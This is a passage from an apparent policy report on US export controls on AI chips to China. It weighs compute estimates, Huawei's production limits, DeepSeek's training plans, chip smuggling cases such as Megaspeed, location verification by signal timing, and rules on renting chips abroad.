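- 23 million × 0.19 ≈ 4.4 million.

Huawei will supply about 880,000, so the lost purchases are roughly three to five times Huawei's whole output. This is a rough guess, because some of the earlier purchases were stockpiling, and American demand has since grown sharply, which would have reduced China's share even under free trade.

China's technology companies also spend less. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, and four Chinese companies about $102 billion. That ratio of 7.5 to 1 is close to the 7 to 1 ratio in computing power since 2022. The controls may be partly responsible for the lower spending, because a company that cannot buy the chips it wants has less reason to budget for them.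 The similar ratios therefore do not show that money alone explains the difference in computing power.

### Companies with money and no chips

The behaviour of Chinese developers helps to show whether they are short of money or short of chips. On 20 May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered questions from investors, and a transcript leaked in July. In it he says that American companies' main advantage is computing power, not talent. According to Spider's Web's *DeepSeek miał być wart 74 mld dol. Jeden wyciek zmienił wszystko* (2026), the shortage of processors hurts the quality of Chinese models, limits experiments and makes it harder to keep the best staff. Liang says DeepSeek has about 20,000 chips of NVIDIA's H100 generation and buys every one it can find at a reasonable price.

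DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, and Liang had a reason to call chips the bottleneck because he wanted investors to pay for them. But DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round, including about 20 billion from Liang himself, according to Jiemian News' *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026). That would buy at most 200,000 of Huawei's best AI card, the Ascend 950DT, at the price Huawei was quoting in September, but Huawei had reportedly allocated DeepSeek 16,000 chips.

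Other companies face the same problem. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was so short of computing power in 2026 that the small chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX gave it processors that Iluvatar had meant to use itself. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* reported that Huawei had raised the indicated price of its 950DT chip by 20 to 50 per cent within two months, to more than 250,000 yuan. The price of the older Ascend 910C had risen from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000 since January.

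Memory was scarce worldwide in 2026, so rising prices alone do not show that the controls were responsible. The gap between Chinese and foreign prices is better evidence, because the controls explain it and a worldwide shortage does not. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Chinese chipmakers relied increasingly on the grey market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), where it typically cost several times what buyers elsewhere paid.

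A chip shortage should also affect a company's ability to serve its customers. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimated that 16,000 Ascend chips could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day running DeepSeek's large V4 Pro model, or 11 to 17 trillion running the smaller V4 Flash. He estimated demand for DeepSeek's paid services at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. The chips could therefore meet that demand with the small model but perhaps not with the large one, and DeepSeek planned surcharges for peak hours.

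Still, Chinese people and companies use AI heavily. Token use across the country reached 140 trillion a day in March 2026, and Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* says the national statistics office reported several hundred trillion by July. The controls have not stopped AI from spreading through the Chinese economy, though they seem to have made the largest models more expensive to offer.

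### What Huawei can make

Huawei's production shows the shortage from the supply side. Epoch expects the company to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. NVIDIA will make 5.9 million, and each is so much more powerful that Huawei's output comes to less than 4 per cent of NVIDIA's in computing power. The estimate for 2026 depends on where the memory comes from:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
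|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, from the stockpile or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16 per cent of the chips have Chinese HBM, and even that figure may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its own HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR around the shortage. The chip handles the stage at which a model reads a user's prompt, which can use slower memory than writing the answer.

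The processors themselves are the other limit. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has to print them without extreme ultraviolet machines. Its best process fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process behind NVIDIA's Rubin. It also produces more defective chips, and larger chips suffer most. In an example of Epoch's, 70 per cent of Huawei's phone chips work, each with an area of 137 square millimetres. The same density of defects would leave

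0.7^(665 ÷ 137) ≈ 18 per cent

of processors the size of those in the Ascend 910C in working order, and 35 per cent of the smaller ones in the Ascend 950. Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC, whereas the 950 relies much more on SMIC, and Epoch thinks Huawei shrank the design for this reason. So Huawei's newest AI chip has a lower total processing performance than the one it replaces. It is hard to explain that without the controls.

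Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the company's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch ranks as the largest in the world.

Epoch expects Huawei's output to stay around 1 per cent of NVIDIA's through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese HBM. This forecast assumes that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, raises its monthly production of HBM wafers from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as NVIDIA. That is difficult to reconcile with Epoch's figures for 2026, which imply that a thirteenfold increase would be enough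 to reach half.

Domestic chipmakers' share of the Chinese market doesn't show how much computing power China has. TrendForce (2026), a Taiwanese market research company, predicted in August that domestic chips would take nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end AI chip market that year, based on its own checks of the supply chain. Even if that proves right, the controls have shrunk the market, so 90 per cent of it may provide less computing power than 30 per cent of an open market would. TrendForce also made the prediction before ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s, and before Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than $35 billion worth of NVIDIA's weaker graphics cards. That is nearly three times the $12 billion that Huawei expected to earn from all its AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

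### Strong models from fewer chips

The best evidence against the controls is what Chinese developers have built in spite of them. Meituan, a company best known for food delivery, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters (the same thing as weights) but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. A standard rule puts training computation at six operations per active parameter per token, and Meituan used about 35 trillion tokens:

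6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

Training LongCat took a tenth of the compute threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have taken 33 times as much compute if the model had used all its parameters for every token. Cunningham calculates that the final run would have lasted about 33 days. He finds Meituan's account consistent, though nobody outside the company can verify it. LongCat performs about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best models, so it shows that China can train a large model without NVIDIA chips, but not yet a leading one.

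DeepSeek's progress with Huawei's chips supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them and gave up, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. In April 2026 it released V4, adapted to run on Huawei's hardware. In June the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips for V4 Pro's post-training, the refinement that follows the main training run (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Feng (2026) noted in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chips were good at running models but still struggled with training them.

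The next step would be to train a whole model on Huawei chips. On 3 November 2026, the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily cited industry sources as saying that DeepSeek will use the Ascend 950 to train V5, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This fits what Liang had told investors. He expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Training V5 on Huawei chips is still a plan, and DeepSeek's previous attempt failed.

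Training on Huawei's chips would also be slow. Cunningham estimates that one NVIDIA GB300 matches three to five Ascend chips when running a model, and eight to ten when training one. A final training run the size of Kimi K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, compared with around five days on as many GB300s. A developer could tolerate a 49-day run, but would lose more time on the experiments that come before it, because the final run may use a fifth or less of the computing power that goes into a new model, and most of the rest goes on experiments.

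Supporters of the controls can also point out that some strong Chinese models may owe their quality to restricted American chips. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other companies developed their latest models on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. If he is right, those models are evidence of weak enforcement and cannot show that developers do well without the chips.

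An estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours the controls, suggests how large the effect on models might be. As Heffernan relays it, an American advantage of 16 to 1 in training computation should produce a lead of about 13 months, and distillation from American models cuts that roughly in half, to the six and a half months observed. Suppose that free trade would have given Chinese developers four times as much computing power, so that the American advantage was only 4 to 1. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the advantage, it would have been

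13 × log(4) ÷ log(16) = 6.5 months

before distillation and a little over three months after it. The controls would then account for about half of the present gap.

This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Amodei assumed in 2025 that costs fall fourfold each year. At that rate, an advantage of 16 to 1 should produce a lead of two years, but the Chinese models are much closer than that. Still, the estimate suggests that a successful control might cause a delay of some months. Supporters and critics could accept that figure and still disagree about how much the delay matters.

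### Did the controls cause Chinese self-reliance?

The record supports Sullivan's reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls of October 2022. China set up a national chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and in 2015 its *Made in China 2025* plan set a target of making 70 per cent of core components and materials at home within ten years. Huawei launched its first Ascend processor for training AI in 2019.

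The controls may still have sped up China's efforts to build its own chip industry. The second round of China's chip fund, in 2019, was about 204 billion yuan, 47 per cent larger than the first. The third, in 2024, was 344 billion, 69 per cent larger than the second. But Washington had also imposed controls before 2022. It cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020. The 2019 round may already have been a response to American pressure, which makes it a poor baseline for judging the 2024 round.

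The people closest to the industry say the controls helped it. TrendForce writes that China's AI sector sped up its efforts to build a domestic supply chain, and Liang reportedly told his investors the same. Epoch thinks that developers who cannot get NVIDIA's chips have begun to help Huawei improve its own, as supporters of chip sales to China feared, but that this is still at an early stage. DeepSeek looks like an example of such help, from its failed R2 run to its plans for V5.

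The Institute for Progress replies that selling American chips would hardly have slowed this down, because Beijing can create demand for Huawei's chips by restricting imports, and Huawei already cannot make enough to meet demand. Beijing's conduct over the H20 and H200 supports the claim about imports. Liang seems to agree about the shortage. OhmyNews' *엔비디아와 다른 길을 가겠다는 화웨이의 선언* quotes him as saying that the only problem with domestic chips is production capacity.

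Economists have found it easier to measure what controls cost American companies than how they affect Chinese AI. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani and three co-authors studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not target, and together lost about $130 billion in market value. The dropped customers had to buy elsewhere, which could help Chinese suppliers. But the study covers many kinds of goods and does not measure whether Chinese AI slowed. Patent counts would not show that either, because a company can file more patents without making more chips.

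A ban on chips works within months, because the buyer's next order does not arrive, but it also sends customers to Huawei. A ban on chipmaking machines takes years to have its full effect, because a factory keeps using the equipment it has and only falls behind when its competitors move to a newer process. SMIC could still expand after the controls, and it planned to raise its output of advanced wafers fivefold in two years. Epoch expects SMIC's transistor density to stay at about half of TSMC's through 2030.

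The chip and machine controls therefore depend on each other. Banning only chips would have given Huawei a protected market and the means to supply it, while banning only machines would have let Chinese companies keep buying from NVIDIA. The self-reliance argument is strong against a ban on chips alone, but much weaker while the machine controls hold.

Chinese companies look for the gaps in those controls. Huawei stacks one layer of processor on top of another to make up for SMIC's larger transistors. It began with its phone chips in 2026 and plans to extend the technique to its AI chips in 2030. The controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers together. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes such machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter.

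### Evidence that would settle it

Huawei's output in 2027 and 2028 will be the first good test of the controls on chipmaking machines and memory, because Epoch expects the company to use up its foreign memory stockpile in 2026. Epoch projects that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028. If it made 5 million without large-scale smuggling, the controls would have failed, and critics would be right that China can make its own substitutes.

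DeepSeek's V5 will test how much Chinese developers still need NVIDIA. The US government's testers estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight months behind American models. If V5 were trained entirely on Huawei's chips and were no further behind, that would count heavily against the chip controls, but DeepSeek would have to publish enough about the training for outsiders to check it.

The most direct evidence would be a change in the capability gap after the rules changed. The United States tightened its controls in November 2026, and NVIDIA stopped its licensed sales that month. Chips take time to install and models take time to train, so the effect should appear in the models of 2028. If computing power matters as much as supporters of the controls believe, the gap on the same tests should be clearly wider than seven months by then.

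Loosening the controls would test both sides' predictions. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If the United States allowed such a sale and Beijing accepted it, supporters of the controls would expect the gap between American and Chinese models to shrink within about two years. Those who believe that sales hold Huawei back would expect its orders to fall and its software to improve more slowly. To interpret either result, researchers would also need to track smuggling, rented computing power and distillation over the same years, because a change in any of them could affect the gap as much as the chips did.

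## Smuggling, and how the chip rules are enforced

American export law does not bind a chip dealer in Shenzhen. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that reselling restricted NVIDIA chips is legal in China, and that in 2024 the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores there that claimed to sell them. US officials therefore have to catch chips before they reach China, often in a third country, where they need the help of a government that did not write the rule.

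### How chips leave the legal route

In the larger public cases, a company that can lawfully buy chips orders servers containing them from a server maker, naming a destination and a use that raise no objection. It then passes the servers to brokers, who move them to China. Some of these companies exist mainly to place orders, while others run real data centres, so their purchases look ordinary.

Smuggling chips usually requires someone to make a false statement, which prosecutors may find easier to prove than where the chips ended up. In February 2025, Singapore charged three people who had allegedly declared Malaysia as the final destination of servers that may have gone elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement*. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors had to treat the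 case as fraud.

Reshipment can also leave traces in trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as different treatment of goods in transit, so the mismatch gives investigators a lead but doesn't prove smuggling.

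### How many chips get through

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips into China in 2023, or at most a few thousand (CNAS 2023). Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, with a 90 per cent range of 20,000 to 800,000.

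Epoch AI has since built on that work, estimating that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It based the total on estimates of both how many chips smugglers obtained and how many they sold.

On the supply side, Epoch added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to the equivalent of about 282,000 H100s. It scaled this figure down because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It also scaled the figure up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of diverted computing power is detected, though the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. The median estimate was 530,000. Without the downward adjustment, it would have been about 282,000 ÷ 0.25 = 1.1 million.

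For the resale side, Epoch used CNAS's method of multiplying the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. It estimated that 38 to 150 vendors were active in 2024 and that each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips, which gave a median of 700,000. The two results are close, but both rest partly on the same news reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Epoch says that known cases come to about a quarter of the computing power China had imported legally or made itself, which implies a legal stock of roughly 1.2 million H100s. The smuggled share of the total is then

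660,000 ÷ (1,200,000 + 660,000) ≈ 35 per cent.

Smuggled chips would make up 19 or 57 per cent of China's computing power at the two ends of Epoch's range. The share also depends on what counts as China's computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely abroad and arrives at a total of 2.8 million H100s, of which smuggled chips would make up about 24 per cent. None of these figures covers 2026, when the authorities broke up several large smuggling operations.

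Two cases, one concerning the American server maker Supermicro and the other Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, account for about 90 per cent of the chips in Epoch's list of suspected diversions. If the allegations in both cases were wrong, the supply-side estimate would lose most of its evidence. Epoch does allow for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

### What prosecutors have proved

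In October 2025 Hao Global, a company in Houston, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department seized $50 million in NVIDIA products and cash, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). Based on the plea agreement, Epoch believes that the equivalent of 1,776 H100s reached China, well under 1 per cent of the chips in its list.

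The Supermicro case is much larger, and its central claims are unproven. Federal prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. They say the front company could not have stored or used that many servers, and that brokers sent most of them to China. But the indictment specifies only $510 million worth that reached China, in April and May 2025. Epoch's figure for the case depends on how much of the remaining $2 billion also reached China.

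Prosecutors in Florida have charged two Americans and two Chinese nationals over exports of NVIDIA processors to China between September 2023 and November 2025. The US Department of Justice's *US Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the accusations but reports no court finding. By November 2026 the department had charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars in total.

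Claims that particular Chinese models depended on smuggled chips are weaker still. In early 2025 a committee of the House of Representatives alleged that DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through companies in Singapore, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick made a similar accusation. NVIDIA said it had no reason to believe that DeepSeek had obtained any controlled products from Singapore. Will DePue's later claim about models developed on Blackwell chips is also an allegation. It is plausible, because Blackwell chips were on sale in China in 2025. But a company could also have used them in a foreign data centre, which was generally lawful at the time and would not have involved smuggling.

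### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, worth $4.6 billion or more, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch cites. NVIDIA's staff found servers containing about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage, in transit or somewhere the staff did not look.

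The Commerce Department opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed in Singapore and interviewed its chief executive, and NVIDIA put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal part of the investigation. The two departments published this timeline on 16 November 2026 but announced no charges (Legal 500, *The Megaspeed Investigation*, 2026).

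*US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, by Eastland and Diaz, reports that American investigators are examining who owns Megaspeed as well as where its chips are. Ownership could matter even if every chip stayed in Malaysia, because if Megaspeed's ultimate parent were in China, the headquarters test would have required a licence for the company's chips since November 2023.

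In February 2025, Singapore started its own inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases. The Ministry of Home Affairs stresses in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that no foreign government had asked for it. The companies under investigation had sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know where the servers went next. The ministry says it first learned of Washington's interest in Megaspeed when the American inspectors came in June, so the two governments had been investigating the same company separately for four months.

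In February 2026 the Singapore police concluded that they had too little evidence to charge the former chief executive over the declarations. They warned her for playing down her role in the company, and Singapore barred her from returning. Megaspeed and six other people are still under investigation, but none of the six has been in Singapore since the investigations began, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*.

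The case became a political dispute in Washington in November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Bessent asked why Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List. Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026) reports that he said the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of War and the US Trade Representative had agreed for months that it should be listed, "but Commerce has the pen". Republican Senator Pete Ricketts also said that other departments had supported the listing, and Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of ignoring repeated warnings.

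Bessent's account is hard to reconcile with the formal procedure. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2024) that a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides on additions to the list by majority vote. If the Treasury had taken part, then the Treasury, State and Defense (now the Department of War) could have outvoted Commerce and Energy. Either the committee never voted or the agreement was weaker than Bessent suggested. Commerce chairs the committee, which may be what he meant by the pen.

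The department may have held back to protect the criminal investigation, but it also listed no new organisations between October 2025 and November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). That period largely coincides with the trade truce with China, so the delay over Megaspeed may have had the same cause as the delay over DeepSeek.

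On 23 November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, which is a much lower standard than proof of diversion. One of the companies is a Singapore unit of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which had rented much of Megaspeed's hardware. Alibaba called the listing erroneous and denied that its unit had ever diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

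Malaysia's trade ministry said that two of the seven listed companies were Malaysian, including Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix, and that it would tell the country's data centres not to host or serve any of the seven, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. The ministry has not said publicly whether the missing servers ever left Malaysia. In Indonesia, police found empty server racks when they raided another Megaspeed subsidiary, according to a headline carried by Head Topics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. The racks could be empty because the servers were diverted, or because they were lawfully sold or moved.

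### Licences and inspections

A licence application lets officials investigate a buyer before the chips leave. They can check who owns it, whether it has enough power and space for the servers, and whether the order makes sense for its business. Until November 2026, however, a front company in Malaysia could avoid these checks altogether by concealing its Chinese owners. Licences will now cover more of these sales, but officials will still have to rely mostly on documents the applicant supplies.

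BIS can also visit the buyer after delivery. A visit can be effective with a small sample. Suppose inspectors had a full list of Megaspeed's 136,000 processors, picked ten at random and asked to see them. If only 86,000 were still there, the chance that all ten were present would be

(86,000 ÷ 136,000)¹⁰ ≈ 1 per cent.

Smaller diversions are harder to find. If a company had diverted 1 per cent of its chips, inspectors would need to check about 300 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

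These odds assume that the inspectors choose the chips, that the company has no time to prepare and that each chip is what its label says. In practice, smugglers who expected an inspection have copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other servers, according to an investigation by The Information that Allen cites in *Written Testimony*.

BIS has few people for this work. In 2023 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. One officer can visit only a small share of buyers, and needs the host government's cooperation for each visit. BIS therefore relies heavily on tips and on the sellers' own checks. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. Rewards might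 uncover cases that inspectors would miss, because a front company's staff know where its servers went.

### Lists, penalties and the seller's judgement

The Entity List is effective against companies that have customers, buildings and a reputation to lose. A front company has little to lose, and its owners can register another if the first is listed. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, BIS must also name each subsidiary separately, which makes the list easier to evade. Listing Megaspeed, for example, would not by itself have covered Speedmatrix.

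Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, argues that the listing of Megaspeed has almost no effect on its ability to buy NVIDIA's processors. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and BIS did not give Megaspeed a "Footnote 4" designation, which would have extended the restrictions to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that other rules already cover advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that the listing turns a licence requirement into a likely refusal. That seems right for the most powerful chips, but the missing designation could still let Megaspeed buy weaker foreign-made ones.

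Penalties can deter a company that expects to be caught. The maximum civil penalty under US export law is normally twice the value of the transaction, and a wilful offender faces up to 20 years in prison. Epoch says that smuggled chips can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A smuggler who buys $100 million worth would then gain $50 million to $100 million before costs. If one smuggler in four paid the maximum fine, the average fine would be

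0.25 × $200 million = $50 million,

which at best cancels the profit. This flatters the system, because a quarter is Epoch's guess at how much smuggling comes to light, and far fewer smugglers pay a fine. The threat of prison adds to the deterrent for people whom American courts can reach. Commerce says its financial penalties have risen eighteenfold compared with the Biden administration, but that figure covers all export control cases.

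The seller often knows the customer better than any official does, and the EAR's broad definition of "knowledge" gives the seller a reason to ask questions. NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS added the company to the Entity List, but only the listing bound other suppliers. A seller's inspections also don't always prevent smuggling. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger an inspection by NVIDIA, yet Epoch counts those chips among the ones that reached China. NVIDIA also earns money from every sale it approves, which is a reason not to leave the judgement to the company alone.

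### Timing a signal

A chip that could prove where it is would make inspectors less dependent on paperwork. The usual proposal is to have a trusted server send the chip a message that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and to time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so if the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the chip's distance from the server is at most

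300 × t ÷ 2 = 150 × t kilometres.

Suppose a trusted server in Singapore checks the location of a chip at Kenari, the invented data centre across the strait in Johor. If the chip replies within 2 milliseconds, it is within 300 kilometres of the server. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 2 × 2,600 ÷ 300 ≈ 17 milliseconds. The real reply from Shenzhen would take 26 milliseconds or more, since light in optical fibre travels at only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The verifier should still calculate with 300 kilometres per millisecond, because part of the signal's route might be by radio.

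A slow reply narrows down the chip's location much less. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometres away, a range that includes both Johor and Shenzhen. The delay may come from a long distance, a busy network or a roundabout route. Even the time the chip takes to compute its answer counts, since each millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the limit. The method therefore needs trusted servers close to where chips are supposed to be. It also cannot show which side of a nearby border a chip is on.

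Timing shows the location of whatever holds the key, so the result is only as reliable as the protection of that key. A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not reply, which should lead to an inspection but does not prove smuggling. A quick reply from Johor also does not show who is using the chip, since a company in Shenzhen could be renting it.

### NVIDIA's tool and the Chip Security Act

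On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence tool if they are based outside the United States. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their processors for BIS audits. Jensen Huang, whom the board had reinstated as chief executive a week earlier, presented it as part of a wider compliance programme that includes a new chief compliance officer and continued visits to customers.

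Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 processors, less than 2 per cent of the number Epoch estimates NVIDIA will make in 2026. The requirement applies to neoclouds, so a front company that claimed to be buying servers for another business might escape it. NVIDIA has not said how it will enforce the requirement or what will happen to a customer who ignores it, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

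Congress may require some form of verification. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. In the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, this mechanism could be a timed signal, an inspection or a statement from the company. Commerce would choose, so the law could bring in a new kind of evidence or only more paperwork. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones, so a company might have time to prepare.

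The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and a sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. The company's announcement two weeks later makes it harder to argue that verifying location is impossible, though it does not show that the tool would withstand a determined smuggler.

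Cost is not much of an obstacle for the government. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require $12 million of spending by 2031. At $200,000 per official per year, that would pay for about a dozen people, which suggests that checking would be limited. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December 2026 to include the act in the annual defence bill, but neither chamber had yet passed the final text.

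Supporters also see the act as a way to treat other countries less harshly. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that campaigns for it, argues that without location checks BIS must choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and more exports, which mean more smuggling. With reliable checks, BIS could let a Malaysian telecoms company buy chips on the same terms as an American data centre next door, because it could see whether either's chips had moved. That would remove much of the reason for a country-based rule against diversion. But some foreign buyers may be as suspicious of hardware that reports its location to Americans as Beijing was of the H20.

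## Renting restricted chips abroad, and the rule of November 2026

A location check cannot catch a company that rents chips abroad, because the chips are where their owner declared them to be. ByteDance, for example, arranged to use about 36,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which it would not own, through Aolani, a cloud operator in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware reported that NVIDIA had no objection and that the deal complied with US export controls.

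In November 2026 the US government restricted this kind of deal. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. Agencies rarely announce that someone else wrote their regulations, and WilmerHale took the announcement as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

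### Why renting was lawful

A company that rents computing time receives the results of the computation but doesn't receive the chips. BIS therefore advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The October 2023 chip rule made the position less clear. It required a licence for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, even if they were shipped elsewhere. But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) pointed out that the rule did not expressly cover computing power delivered as a service. According to TechSpot, the AI Diffusion Rule would have treated leasing restricted chips abroad to Chinese customers as a violation, but BIS dropped that rule before companies had to comply. A Malaysian operator could then buy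 H100s and lease them to Alibaba. A data-centre executive in Singapore told reporters that this was "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on NVIDIA chips in Southeast Asia. Rented chips are good enough for training a leading model or analysing intelligence, though a military needs chips in its own hands for autonomous weapons and battlefield decisions. A ban on shipments that still allows renting therefore leaves China able to do much of what the controls are meant to prevent.

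### How much computing power China rents

Cassia King estimated the size of the rental market in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026). King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025, then subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not rent out computing power, which left about 16 million. American AI laboratories had reserved much of that, so about 9 million were available to rent.

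That is a ceiling, since Chinese companies cannot be renting everything on the market. King's low estimate is 670,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.86 million at home at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Rented chips would then make up at least

670,000 ÷ (1,860,000 + 670,000) ≈ 26 per cent

of the computing power that Chinese companies use. Even at the low end, renting would supply about as much as Epoch's central estimate for smuggling.

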